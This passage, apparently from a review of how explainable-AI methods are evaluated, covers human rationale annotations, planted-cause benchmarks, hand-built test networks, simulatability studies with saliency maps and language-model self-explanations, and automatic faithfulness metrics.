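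That gap is small in absolute terms but large relative to an average of 0.29. It probably overstates the difference between groups, because the highest and lowest of six scores would differ by chance even if the groups did not, and each text had just one annotator per group. The 16 models aren't independent confirmations either, because Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared them all with the same marks. The study is good evidence that the choice of annotators can change a score, but weaker evidence about which groups the models resemble.

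The usual response to disagreement is a majority vote, which can erase useful information. In an example from *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read a hostile comment about immigration. Two labelled it hate speech and marked mostly words for the groups it attacks. The third labelled it merely offensive and was the only one to mark the word "idiot". A majority vote removes "idiot" from the reference rationale, although the word may well be why that annotator chose a different label. A soft rationale keeps it with a weight of one third.

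Muscato and colleagues trained models on several versions of the marks: majority votes, soft rationales, the union of everything anyone had marked, and randomly sampled words. The data were 20,000 English posts with three annotators each and 7,000 Portuguese comments with two. On the English posts, different annotators' marks overlapped with an average IoU of 0.35. A method that reproduced one annotator's marks perfectly would therefore often score below the usual 0.5 threshold when compared with another's.

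The results are more mixed than the researchers' conclusion that softer versions generally score better. With the training technique that produced the most human-like highlights, the best soft version raised token F1 on the English posts from 0.65 to 0.68. On the Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more, the majority vote scored best on every measure of agreement with people, with an IoU-based score of 0.72 against 0.43 for the same soft version. On the English posts, a model trained on randomly sampled words had the best IoU-based score (0.56, against 0.54 for the majority vote). This small difference may be noise, since each model was trained with a single random seed, but the score is still a poor guide because random words do as well on it as careful annotation.

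Keeping the disagreement is still better for subjective tasks, because a vote permanently discards information. But it only gives a fuller picture of what people think. A soft reference for the wolf photo would record that annotators disagree about including the tail, but it would still leave out the snow.

### Planting a cause that the model must use

Designers who plant the cause avoid this problem if the model uses what they planted, but high accuracy does not prove that it does. Suppose a hospital stamps a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer. A model can reach perfect accuracy by using the watermark, the tumours or both. The hand-picked wolf photos had the same ambiguity, and only the classifier's output on other photos resolved it.

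Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a mistake in an earlier benchmark. Its designers had given dogs and birds different backgrounds, found that a model was accurate on the background alone, and declared the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone, so an attribution map that highlighted the dog could have been correct.

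Their remedy is to make the original content useless. For a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, and then add the watermark according to the new label. A model that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is no better than chance, so a model that gets 95% right on a reasonably large test set must be using the watermark. The model can also use the watermark's absence. If only the positive images carry a watermark in the corner, an empty corner is good evidence for "negative", and a correct map of a negative image highlights that corner. A benchmark that doesn't account for this will reject correct explanations.

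Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with random labels and one planted alteration, such as a blur, a change of brightness or a watermark. Seventy of the models exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five methods consistently placed it there. The best was SHAP, which scores a part by averaging its effect over many combinations of the other parts. On average, it placed 69% of the attribution in altered regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. Comparing the attributions with annotators' outlines of the birds could not have exposed this failure, because the labels did not depend on the birds.

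The guarantee makes the test less realistic, because the birds are irrelevant at $r = 0.5$, whereas a model in use normally combines several real cues. At intermediate values of $r$ the birds still help, so high accuracy shows that the planted cue contributes but not that the model relies on it alone.

A less drastic approach is to make everything except the object uninformative. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) pasted circles, squares and triangles onto crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, drawing the backgrounds from the same pool for every class. Because their models reached about 99% accuracy, the researchers assume that the models use the shape. This inference is sound, since the background doesn't predict the class, but the models may not use the whole shape. The reference explanation includes every pixel of it, while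 a model could tell a square from a triangle by the corners. A method that correctly highlighted only the corners would lose points.

### Hand-built models and measured references

The remaining doubt disappears if researchers set the model's weights by hand instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this for small neural networks, so that each performs one known operation. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, one input cancels the effect of a second, as a fever drug makes a normal temperature reading less reassuring. They borrow the idea from unit tests in software, which check one small function at a time.

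The tests exposed a bug in Captum, a popular software library. One hand-built network had inputs with no effect on its answer, so DeepLIFT, a widely used attribution method, should have given them scores of zero. Captum's version of DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, which fell to zero after Lee and colleagues corrected how the library applied one step of the method. With a trained model, it would have been hard to tell whether the method or the model caused the error.

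Lee and colleagues ran into that difficulty in their image experiments, which used trained models. With balanced backgrounds, over 90% of the attribution fell inside the object for a convolutional network (the standard kind for images), but only about 70% did for a vision transformer, another kind of network. They suspect that the transformer really does attend to the background. The attribution methods may equally be worse at explaining transformers, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

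Hand-built models are less realistic than trained ones. In the test with cancelling inputs, DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the hand-built version and 0.061 on networks trained on the same task. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so the signal that DeepLIFT follows does not vanish all at once. The hand-built test thus exaggerated a weakness that matters less in the networks people use. Lee and colleagues accept that results on hand-built models may not carry over to real ones, and *AttributionLab* (2023), which proposes another fully synthetic test, concedes that its settings may look primitive next to real data. I would trust these tests more when a method fails than when it passes.

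Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained model and stop assuming anything about what it has learned. They measure it instead. Their images are silhouettes of cartoon birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for a bird, the reference importance of part $j$ is the change when that part disappears:

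$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } j)$$

Erasing the wings from a real photo would leave a hole unlike anything the model had seen. The researchers developed their approach from the original bird dataset, whose training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not unusual to the model. The model need not be accurate, because the reference comes from its own behaviour. The researchers could still test explanations of their time-series classifier, which had an F1 of only 0.63.

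Nine methods mostly scored poorly on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best score was 0.38 for the silhouettes and 0.52 for the time series. One method, the plain gradient, came close to a perfect match on tables of numbers, with 0.98, while five others scored between 0.56 and 0.78. But the reference for tables was the change in output when one input drops by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient. The other methods measure something different, such as the change in output when the input falls to zero.

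A measured reference therefore still includes a human decision about what "important" means. Removing one part at a time also has the same problem as in the example of the husky with snow on both sides. When either of two parts is enough on its own to produce the answer, both get an importance of zero.

### What human marks are still good for

Human marks remain the right reference for measuring plausibility. They can also be used to examine the model instead of the explanation method. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on X-rays in which every image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. A correct map highlights the cross, so it has no overlap with a radiologist's outline of the tumour. That lack of overlap is a useful warning about the classifier, but it is only as reliable as the method that drew the map, so the method must first pass tests with planted causes.

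Marks can also help train models. Carton and colleagues ran RoBERTa on the marked words alone, with and without retraining it on these shortened texts. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these versions was more accurate than the model given the full text. So the marked words are often the ones that matter for the right answer, even where they don't match what an existing model uses.

Once a model has been trained on the annotators' marks, however, its agreement with them loses most of its value as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, consider systems in which one component selects words and another classifies the text from those words alone. In their example, a selector trained to imitate human rationales is given a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was "disappointed"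 that it was so short. The selector could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed". The explanation would match the annotators' mark exactly but omit the word that determined the classification.

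## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Comparing explanations with a reference explanation, even a perfect one, can't show whether readers learn anything from them. One way to find out is to ask people to predict the model's outputs. Someone who has worked out from a few saliency maps that the wolf classifier relies on snow should know what it will output for a husky on a ski slope. Simulatability is the extent to which people can predict a model's outputs, and the basic test for it is called forward simulation.

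### How a forward simulation test works

Participants first study training cases that show an input and the model's output. One group also sees an explanation of each output, while another group does not. Both groups then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. A prediction is right if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the classifier labels a husky in snow "wolf", the right prediction is "wolf". The difference between the two groups' scores measures the effect of the explanations.

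Researchers often hide the explanations during the test, because an explanation of the case being tested can reveal the answer. LIME, for example, normally displays a predicted probability beside its weights, so a participant could read off the output. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical method whose maps encode only the classifier's output. Participants who saw these maps during the test would predict perfectly without learning how the classifier works. If the maps appear only in training, participants have to apply what they have learned to new cases.

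The other easy way to score well is to use prior knowledge. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of a set of photos correctly. A participant who can tell wolves from huskies will predict 90% of its outputs while ignoring the classifier entirely. Researchers can prevent this by choosing photos so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Participants who just name the animal then score 50%, which is chance, while someone who has noticed that the classifier relies on snow can still get nearly everything right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) states the test's assumption that people who predict above chance must have understood something of the model's rule, provided that neither domain knowledge nor visual intuition could have helped them.

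Balancing the cases means participants see far more errors than they would in normal use. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing explanations but not for estimating how well people would predict the model in everyday work.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions and hidden attention checks. Each person saw one kind of explanation for one classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and then predicted its output for seven new ones. The training images stayed available during the test so that participants did not have to memorise them.

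The experiment used three classifiers. The first repeated the wolf and husky case and relied on the background. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that cannot be told apart by overall shape, a task most lay people could not do themselves. The third was a standard network trained on ImageNet, and participants had to predict when it would output "red fox" and when "kit fox", two classes it often confuses. For the wolves and the foxes, the classifier got half of the images shown wrong.

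For each classifier, about 30 people were assigned to each of eight conditions. Six of the conditions used attribution methods:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image
- Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one
- Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel values
- Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer
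- Occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

The seventh group saw no explanations, and the eighth saw a control map that highlighted whatever tends to catch the human eye, regardless of the classifier. Any coloured map might make people look at the images more carefully, and without this control the resulting improvement could be mistaken for understanding of the classifier.

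The researchers scored each method by comparing its group's accuracy with that of the group without explanations:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them. A score above 1 means that the explanations helped. On wolves and huskies, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the outputs in the three rounds, against 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without explanations. The overall score is the average of the three ratios:

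$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) \approx \frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} \approx 1.34$$

In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
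| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The wolf result is the clearest evidence in this literature that saliency maps can teach people something about a model. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and the control map did not improve it, so extra attention can't explain the gain. Participants had to apply what they had learned to photos they had not seen before, whereas the 27 students in the original study only had to mention snow.

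The ratio exaggerates how much smaller the gains were on leaves. People without explanations already predicted about 75% of the leaf classifier's outputs correctly, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, compared with 1.63 for the wolves. The best explanation methods raised accuracy on leaves by almost 10 percentage points.

It is less certain what those participants learned. Colin and colleagues did not control for prior knowledge in the leaf task because they did not expect lay people to have any, but people can acquire knowledge during an experiment. If the classifier is usually right, a map that highlights the veins may help participants learn to recognise the two plant families. They could then predict the classifier's output by naming the plant. This would still be useful, since the researchers wanted to know whether explanations could teach people a strategy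 the classifier had learned, but it would not help anyone predict the classifier's mistakes.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the task. The plain gradient was among the worst methods on the wolf task but among the best on the leaf task. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature explains this. A gradient map breaks a large patch of snow into scattered dots, so the background is hard to recognise as the cause, but it can pick out a vein or the edge of a leaf. Grad-CAM's maps are too coarse for veins but well suited to snow. Only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both tasks. A developer therefore can't choose a method from a single study unless the features in the new task are of a similar size.

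People without explanations correctly predicted about 60% of the model's outputs on the foxes, and none of the six groups with explanations did better overall.

### Where the model looks and what it finds there

Colin and colleagues examined why the maps did not help people on the fox task. They checked whether the maps were less faithful there by using deletion scores, which measure how far the model's score drops when the highlighted pixels are removed. They found no sign of this, and the scores also did not predict which methods helped people on the other two tasks. The researchers also tested whether the maps were too complicated, using the size of the compressed image file as a rough measure of complexity. Simpler maps were more useful on the wolf task, but the fox maps were no more complex than the others.

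They favour a third reason, which is that a saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what the model detects in them. A map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responds to their length, shape or colour. In the wolf task, location is nearly enough to predict the model's answer, because anyone can see that the highlighted background is snow in one photo and grass in another. Location helps less with red foxes and kit foxes, because both have ears in the same place.

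To check this, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using an automatic score that approximates human judgements of similarity. The scores ran from 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes, as the account predicts. The researchers suggest that attribution maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity. The leaf task fits this less well, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 there, as high as any method did on the foxes, yet helped people significantly. With only three tasks, many other differences between them could also explain the pattern.

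*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) offers a better test because it shows what the model detects. It cuts photos into small crops, looks for patterns of internal activity that recur across them, and treats each pattern as a concept. The user sees typical crops for each concept and a map of where it occurs in the photo. In one example, a network labels a photo of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary saliency map highlights a region but doesn't make the reason for the label clear. CRAFT's concepts suggest that the network detected dirt and something resembling the ski pants of people who shovel snow.

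Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks. On wolves and huskies it scored 1.53, well above Grad-CAM, and participants predicted over 95% of the outputs in the last two rounds. On leaves it scored 1.15, slightly above the 1.13 of the best attribution methods. Fel and colleagues reused the other methods' scores from earlier participants, who took part separately, so the small difference on leaves means little, but the difference on wolves and huskies is too large for that to matter.

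On foxes, however, CRAFT scored 0.87, lower than most of the attribution methods. This fits poorly with the "where but not what" account, because showing people the "what" helped most on the task where location was already informative and didn't help on the task it was supposed to improve. CRAFT may have extracted the wrong concepts for foxes. The network's confusions may also follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 photos, in which case no explanation could have succeeded in this test. Fel (2024) considers a related possibility in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same line of work. The problem may lie with the models, which might need training to reason more like people before anyone can follow them.

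### Testing the same people before and after

Two years before CRAFT, Hase and Bansal (2020) introduced several of these precautions in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, including hidden explanations in the forward test, a baseline without explanations and an equal share of model errors. Unlike the CRAFT researchers, they tested each person twice, first without explanations and then with them, and measured the change.

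In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tables of personal data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

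Hase and Bansal also ran a counterfactual simulation test, in which a participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The explanation can stay visible because it concerns the original input. In one case the model had labelled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and an automatic procedure had replaced "sucks" with "bothers", among other changes. LIME's explanation gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which were still in the altered sentence, suggesting that the output would probably stay positive, as it did. The alteration changed the output in half of the cases, so participants could not do well by always predicting the original output.

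Some explanations did not help people predict the model's output for the altered input. Anchor, a method that looks for a condition under which the output almost always stays the same, explained one review's positive classification by the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence had "teary" instead, and people could not tell from the explanation whether the classification would change, because a condition that is enough to produce an output may not be necessary for it.

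The study tested five methods: LIME, Anchor, one that showed the most similar known example (a prototype), one that showed step by step how to edit an input until the output changed, and a combination of all four. The participants were 32 trained undergraduates, ten of whom returned for a second test with different data and a different method. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised participants' accuracy on tabular data by 11 percentage points, and the prototype method raised their accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. The combined explanations had no clear effect, although participants rated them among the highest. Ratings did not predict whether a participant would get the next prediction right.

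Colin and colleagues object that everyone saw the same inputs twice in the same order, so participants might improve through practice. They also object to showing the correct labels, which are irrelevant to predicting a model's output and might bias people. The first objection is sound, because Hase and Bansal's study design leads them to attribute any improvement to the explanations, but seeing the examples a second time could also have helped. However, practice cannot explain the disappointing results, since it should have raised scores for every method. It is also unlikely to explain all of LIME's gain, because people who had the same practice on the same tables with other methods improved by only 0.3 to 5.3 points.

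Sample size is a bigger problem. Most combinations of method and data had only three or four tests, and the margins of error were mostly around 10 percentage points. A method that improved predictions by 5 points, which might well be useful, would look like a failure. The two main tables also contain 20 comparisons, so if no method worked, one would still come out significant by chance on average. Hase and Bansal urge caution because of the small samples. Their study is weak evidence that any particular method fails, and its main value is its design, which others have since used for language models.

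### Predicting a language model's next answer

A user who reads a language model's reason for one answer will form expectations about its answers to related questions. Counterfactual simulation tests those expectations. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to free-text explanations. One of its examples concerns GPT-4, then among the strongest language models. Asked whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and gave the reason that people in Morocco seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer yes again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

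Chen and colleagues had language models write about ten such follow-up questions for each explanation. They kept only those to which the explanation implied an answer, a set that they call $C^*$, and calculated two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average similarity of the questions in } C^*$$

Here $h(x')$ is the answer a person infers from the explanation and $o(x')$ is the model's answer, so precision is the share of inferences that match the model's answers. Generality is higher when an explanation applies to more varied questions. "All birds can fly" applies to more questions than "eagles can fly", but it leads to a wrong prediction about penguins if the model answers that they can't fly.

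People recruited online predicted the models' answers to yes/no questions that require several facts. For a second task, choosing the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the predictions instead. With human predictors, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision between 77% and 84%. Precision was about the same whether a model wrote its reasoning before the answer or justified the answer afterwards. The correlation between precision and how plausible people found an explanation was only about 0.02, whereas different people's plausibility ratings correlated at nearly 0.4.

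The study had no group that predicted without explanations, so the 80% precision doesn't show how much the explanations improved anyone's predictions. Most people would guess that a competent model answers no to "Can penguins fly?", with or without an explanation. Participants were also told to infer what the explanation logically implied, and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Their scores therefore measure how consistently the models followed their stated reasons.

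Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by having 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers first without its explanations and then with them. The volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of these freely, and the other four changed the original question in specific ways, such as adding background facts or turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?"

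Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers out of 700. Two batches of 700 guesses made under identical conditions would differ by about as much, so this is hardly evidence of improvement. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may come from considering the same question a second time, but the explanations evidently made people much surer of their predictions without making those predictions much more accurate.

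The kind of follow-up question made more difference than the explanation did:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes "all", "some" or similar | 82% | 84% |

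When the follow-up question was close to the original, people predicted well by expecting the same answer, so explanations could add little. They did worse than chance when the follow-up reversed an assumption, and explanations barely improved their predictions. A researcher could make the same explanations look slightly helpful or slightly harmful by choosing which of these questions to ask.

The volunteers' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. It helped when it contained a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. One participant read about programmes offering free school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would not answer that lunch was guaranteed for everyone. Another read a comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous. Hong and Roth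 cite the comparison as a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer, and report that such details sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction.

They nevertheless conclude that self-explanations consistently help both people and language models predict the model's behaviour. The language models in their study did improve, with accuracy rising by about 15 points for the stronger one and 30 for the weaker, but the conclusion overstates the benefit to people. The improvement in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also came from language models, so it doesn't show that human readers benefit.

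Yes/no answers make prediction easy to score, but people mostly use language models to write longer texts, and nobody can predict a summary word for word. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore break each explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event" or "include statistics". If a new article contains all of this information, the reader should expect the model's summary to include it. Precision is the share of the units that appear in the summary.

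Six student annotators checked a small set of explanations from GPT-4 Turbo. For news summaries, 81% or 89% of the expected units appeared, depending on whether the model gave its explanation before or after writing. For medical advice, the figures were 51% and 59%. GPT-4 Turbo then replaced the annotators in a larger run on three models, which showed a similar difference between news summaries and medical advice.

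The annotators in this study checked off units in texts they were given rather than making free predictions, so the procedure again measures whether a model does what its explanation implies. The study also had no comparison without explanations, and almost any competent summary of a news article mentions the key event. The medical figures are harder to interpret because the annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly. Still, precision rose to 100% when the researchers gave the model its own explanation and told it to answer accordingly, which suggests that the low scores at least partly reflect the model's behaviour. Medical advice can also change with one new detail. Chest pain during exercise may call for a gentler warm-up, but if the patient has just started taking a caffeine supplement, the sensible advice is to stop taking it.

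### What a correct prediction leaves open

People can predict a model correctly for the wrong reason. A student who thinks the wolf classifier detects snow, rather than any light background, will usually predict its output correctly unless the test includes images like the husky on a pale beach. How informative a forward simulation score is therefore depends on the test cases, which need to include some where likely misunderstandings would lead to wrong predictions.

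An explanation can also improve predictions by giving people information about the task instead of the model. Hong and Roth (2026) tested for this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where a language model predicted other models' answers to questions about short Wikipedia passages. Reading the reasoning that Llama 3 had written for an answer raised the predictor's accuracy on Llama 3's other answers by 24.0 percentage points. The same reasoning raised its accuracy on two different models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama 3. Most of it probably came from information about the passage, which any model reading the same text would use.

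In that experiment, too, the explanations may leak the model's answers. In both examples that Hong and Roth print, the reasoning directly discusses what the follow-up question asks about. In one, the follow-up asks when an "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the reasoning points out that the passage mentions no such office. A predictor who reads this can guess that the model will give no answer, even with no insight into how the model works. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanation. Testing an explanation on a different model, as Hong and Roth did, is an easy check that would be worth adding to studies with people.

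Successful prediction is thus weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, would pass some of these tests because participants could learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error. If there is a proper comparison group, a good score shows that the explanations helped people predict the model's behaviour on cases like those in the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether the ability to predict a model carries over to practical work such as finding its faults.

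A poor score is just as easy to misread. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples by the time they had to predict. Readers may also have information that the model lacks, or lack information that it has. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer with "Omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader would expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, but if the model doesn't class pigs as omnivores, it can answer no without contradicting its explanation.

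When people wrongly predict a language model's output, part of the error may come from the model's own inconsistency. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input. If a model answers yes to a question in seven runs out of ten, a person who understands it perfectly will predict yes and still be wrong in three of them. Researchers who score predictions against a single run will count such errors as failures of the explanation. Running the model several times would let them take its inconsistency into account.

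## Do automatic metrics agree with human results?

A program can score explainability methods on thousands of inputs without human participants. Some researchers hope that these scores can partly replace user studies, but this would work only if methods with better scores also helped people more. In Colin and colleagues' experiment, methods with better deletion scores did not help people more, but other studies have compared more metrics with more kinds of human results.

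### What the metrics calculate

Most metrics for saliency maps alter the image and record how the model's output responds. To compute a deletion score, a program blacks out the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on, and averages the model's score along the way. To compute an insertion score, it starts from a blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If an image has $L$ parts and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked ones, then

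$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(x \text{ without } T_k), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} s(\text{only } T_k)$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a wolf photo has three parts: snow, animal and sky. The "wolf" score is 0.2 for an empty image. Showing the snow adds 0.6, showing the sky adds 0.1, and showing the animal adds nothing. If a map ranks the parts in the order snow, animal, sky, the scores during deletion are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, with an average of 0.425. If a map ranks them animal, sky, snow, the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, with an average of 0.70. The average insertion scores are 0.675 for the first map and 0.40 for the second. Lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion, so the map that puts the snow first correctly does better on both metrics.

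Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the same two effects for a single selection of parts. If the program always replaces missing parts in the same way, $s(x)$ minus the deletion score is the average comprehensiveness over selections of every size, and $s(x)$ minus the insertion score is the average sufficiency.

The replacement often differs between the two metrics, and it can decide the result. Blurred snow is still a light background, which is enough for the wolf classifier to output "wolf". The classifier's "wolf" score might therefore be high before the program restores any pixels, so every map would do well on insertion. Black pixels avoid this problem but produce images unlike anything the model saw in training.

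For counterfactual explanations, the usual metrics describe the size of the change. With $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the changed one and $d$ for the number of features, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, define

$$\text{sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \neq x'_i), \qquad \text{proximity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|$$

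Sparsity counts the features that a counterfactual changes, and proximity adds up the sizes of those changes. Researchers usually prefer low values of both, but the two can conflict. A counterfactual that changes one feature by 0.9 has a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 0.9, while one that changes three features by 0.1 each has a sparsity of 3 and a proximity of 0.3.

Sparsity and proximity don't measure whether a suggested change makes sense to a person. Advice to become ten years younger, for example, changes only one feature, but nobody can follow it. A program can easily check whether a counterfactual is true of the model by running the model on the changed input. Sparsity and proximity are meant to identify which of the many true counterfactuals people would want, so disagreement with people is a more serious objection to these metrics than to a measure of faithfulness.

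### Maps that only look right

The experiment with randomised weights that Mucsányi and colleagues describe comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They randomise the network's weights layer by layer, from the output layer back, until nothing the network learned is left. At each step they measure how similar the new saliency map is to the original.

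For $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so an explanation based on the gradient should change when the weights are randomised. In real networks, maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, but maps from Guided Backpropagation did not. That method computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network.

A bird's outline remained visible in the maps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the picture stays visible regardless of what the network has learned. But they also give each pixel a sign, which shows whether the pixel is evidence for or against the label. When the researchers took the signs into account, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised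 the top layers. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily miss that the explanation had changed completely.

In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images, since nothing in an image predicts its label. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. The researchers argue that if an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

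Passing the test does not show that a method is right, because its maps may change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region. Failing is not always conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that if a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one might both give maps that highlight it. The researchers put several objects in each image and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, but its failure in the original is still a good reason not to rely on it for ordinary photos without further checks.

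### How far the metrics agree with each other

If the metrics disagree with each other, they can't all agree with people. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, calculated five measures of faithfulness for many combinations of models and attribution methods:

- deletion drop, the average fall in the model's score as a program deletes the highest-ranked parts first
- deletion gap, which compares deleting the highest-ranked parts first with deleting the lowest-ranked parts first
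- infidelity, which alters the input at random and compares the change in output with the change that the explanation predicts
- consensus, the similarity to an average of the explanations for several different models
- planted patches, the match with painted patches that determine the label.

The table gives the correlations between the automatic metrics and the human results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Low infidelity is good, so the signs of its correlations are reversed so that a positive number always means agreement.

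| | Deletion gap | Infidelity | Consensus | Planted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion drop | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Deletion gap | | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Infidelity | | | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| Consensus | | | | −0.08 |

Deletion gap, infidelity and consensus agree moderately with each other. Most other pairs agree weakly or not at all, although all five metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness.

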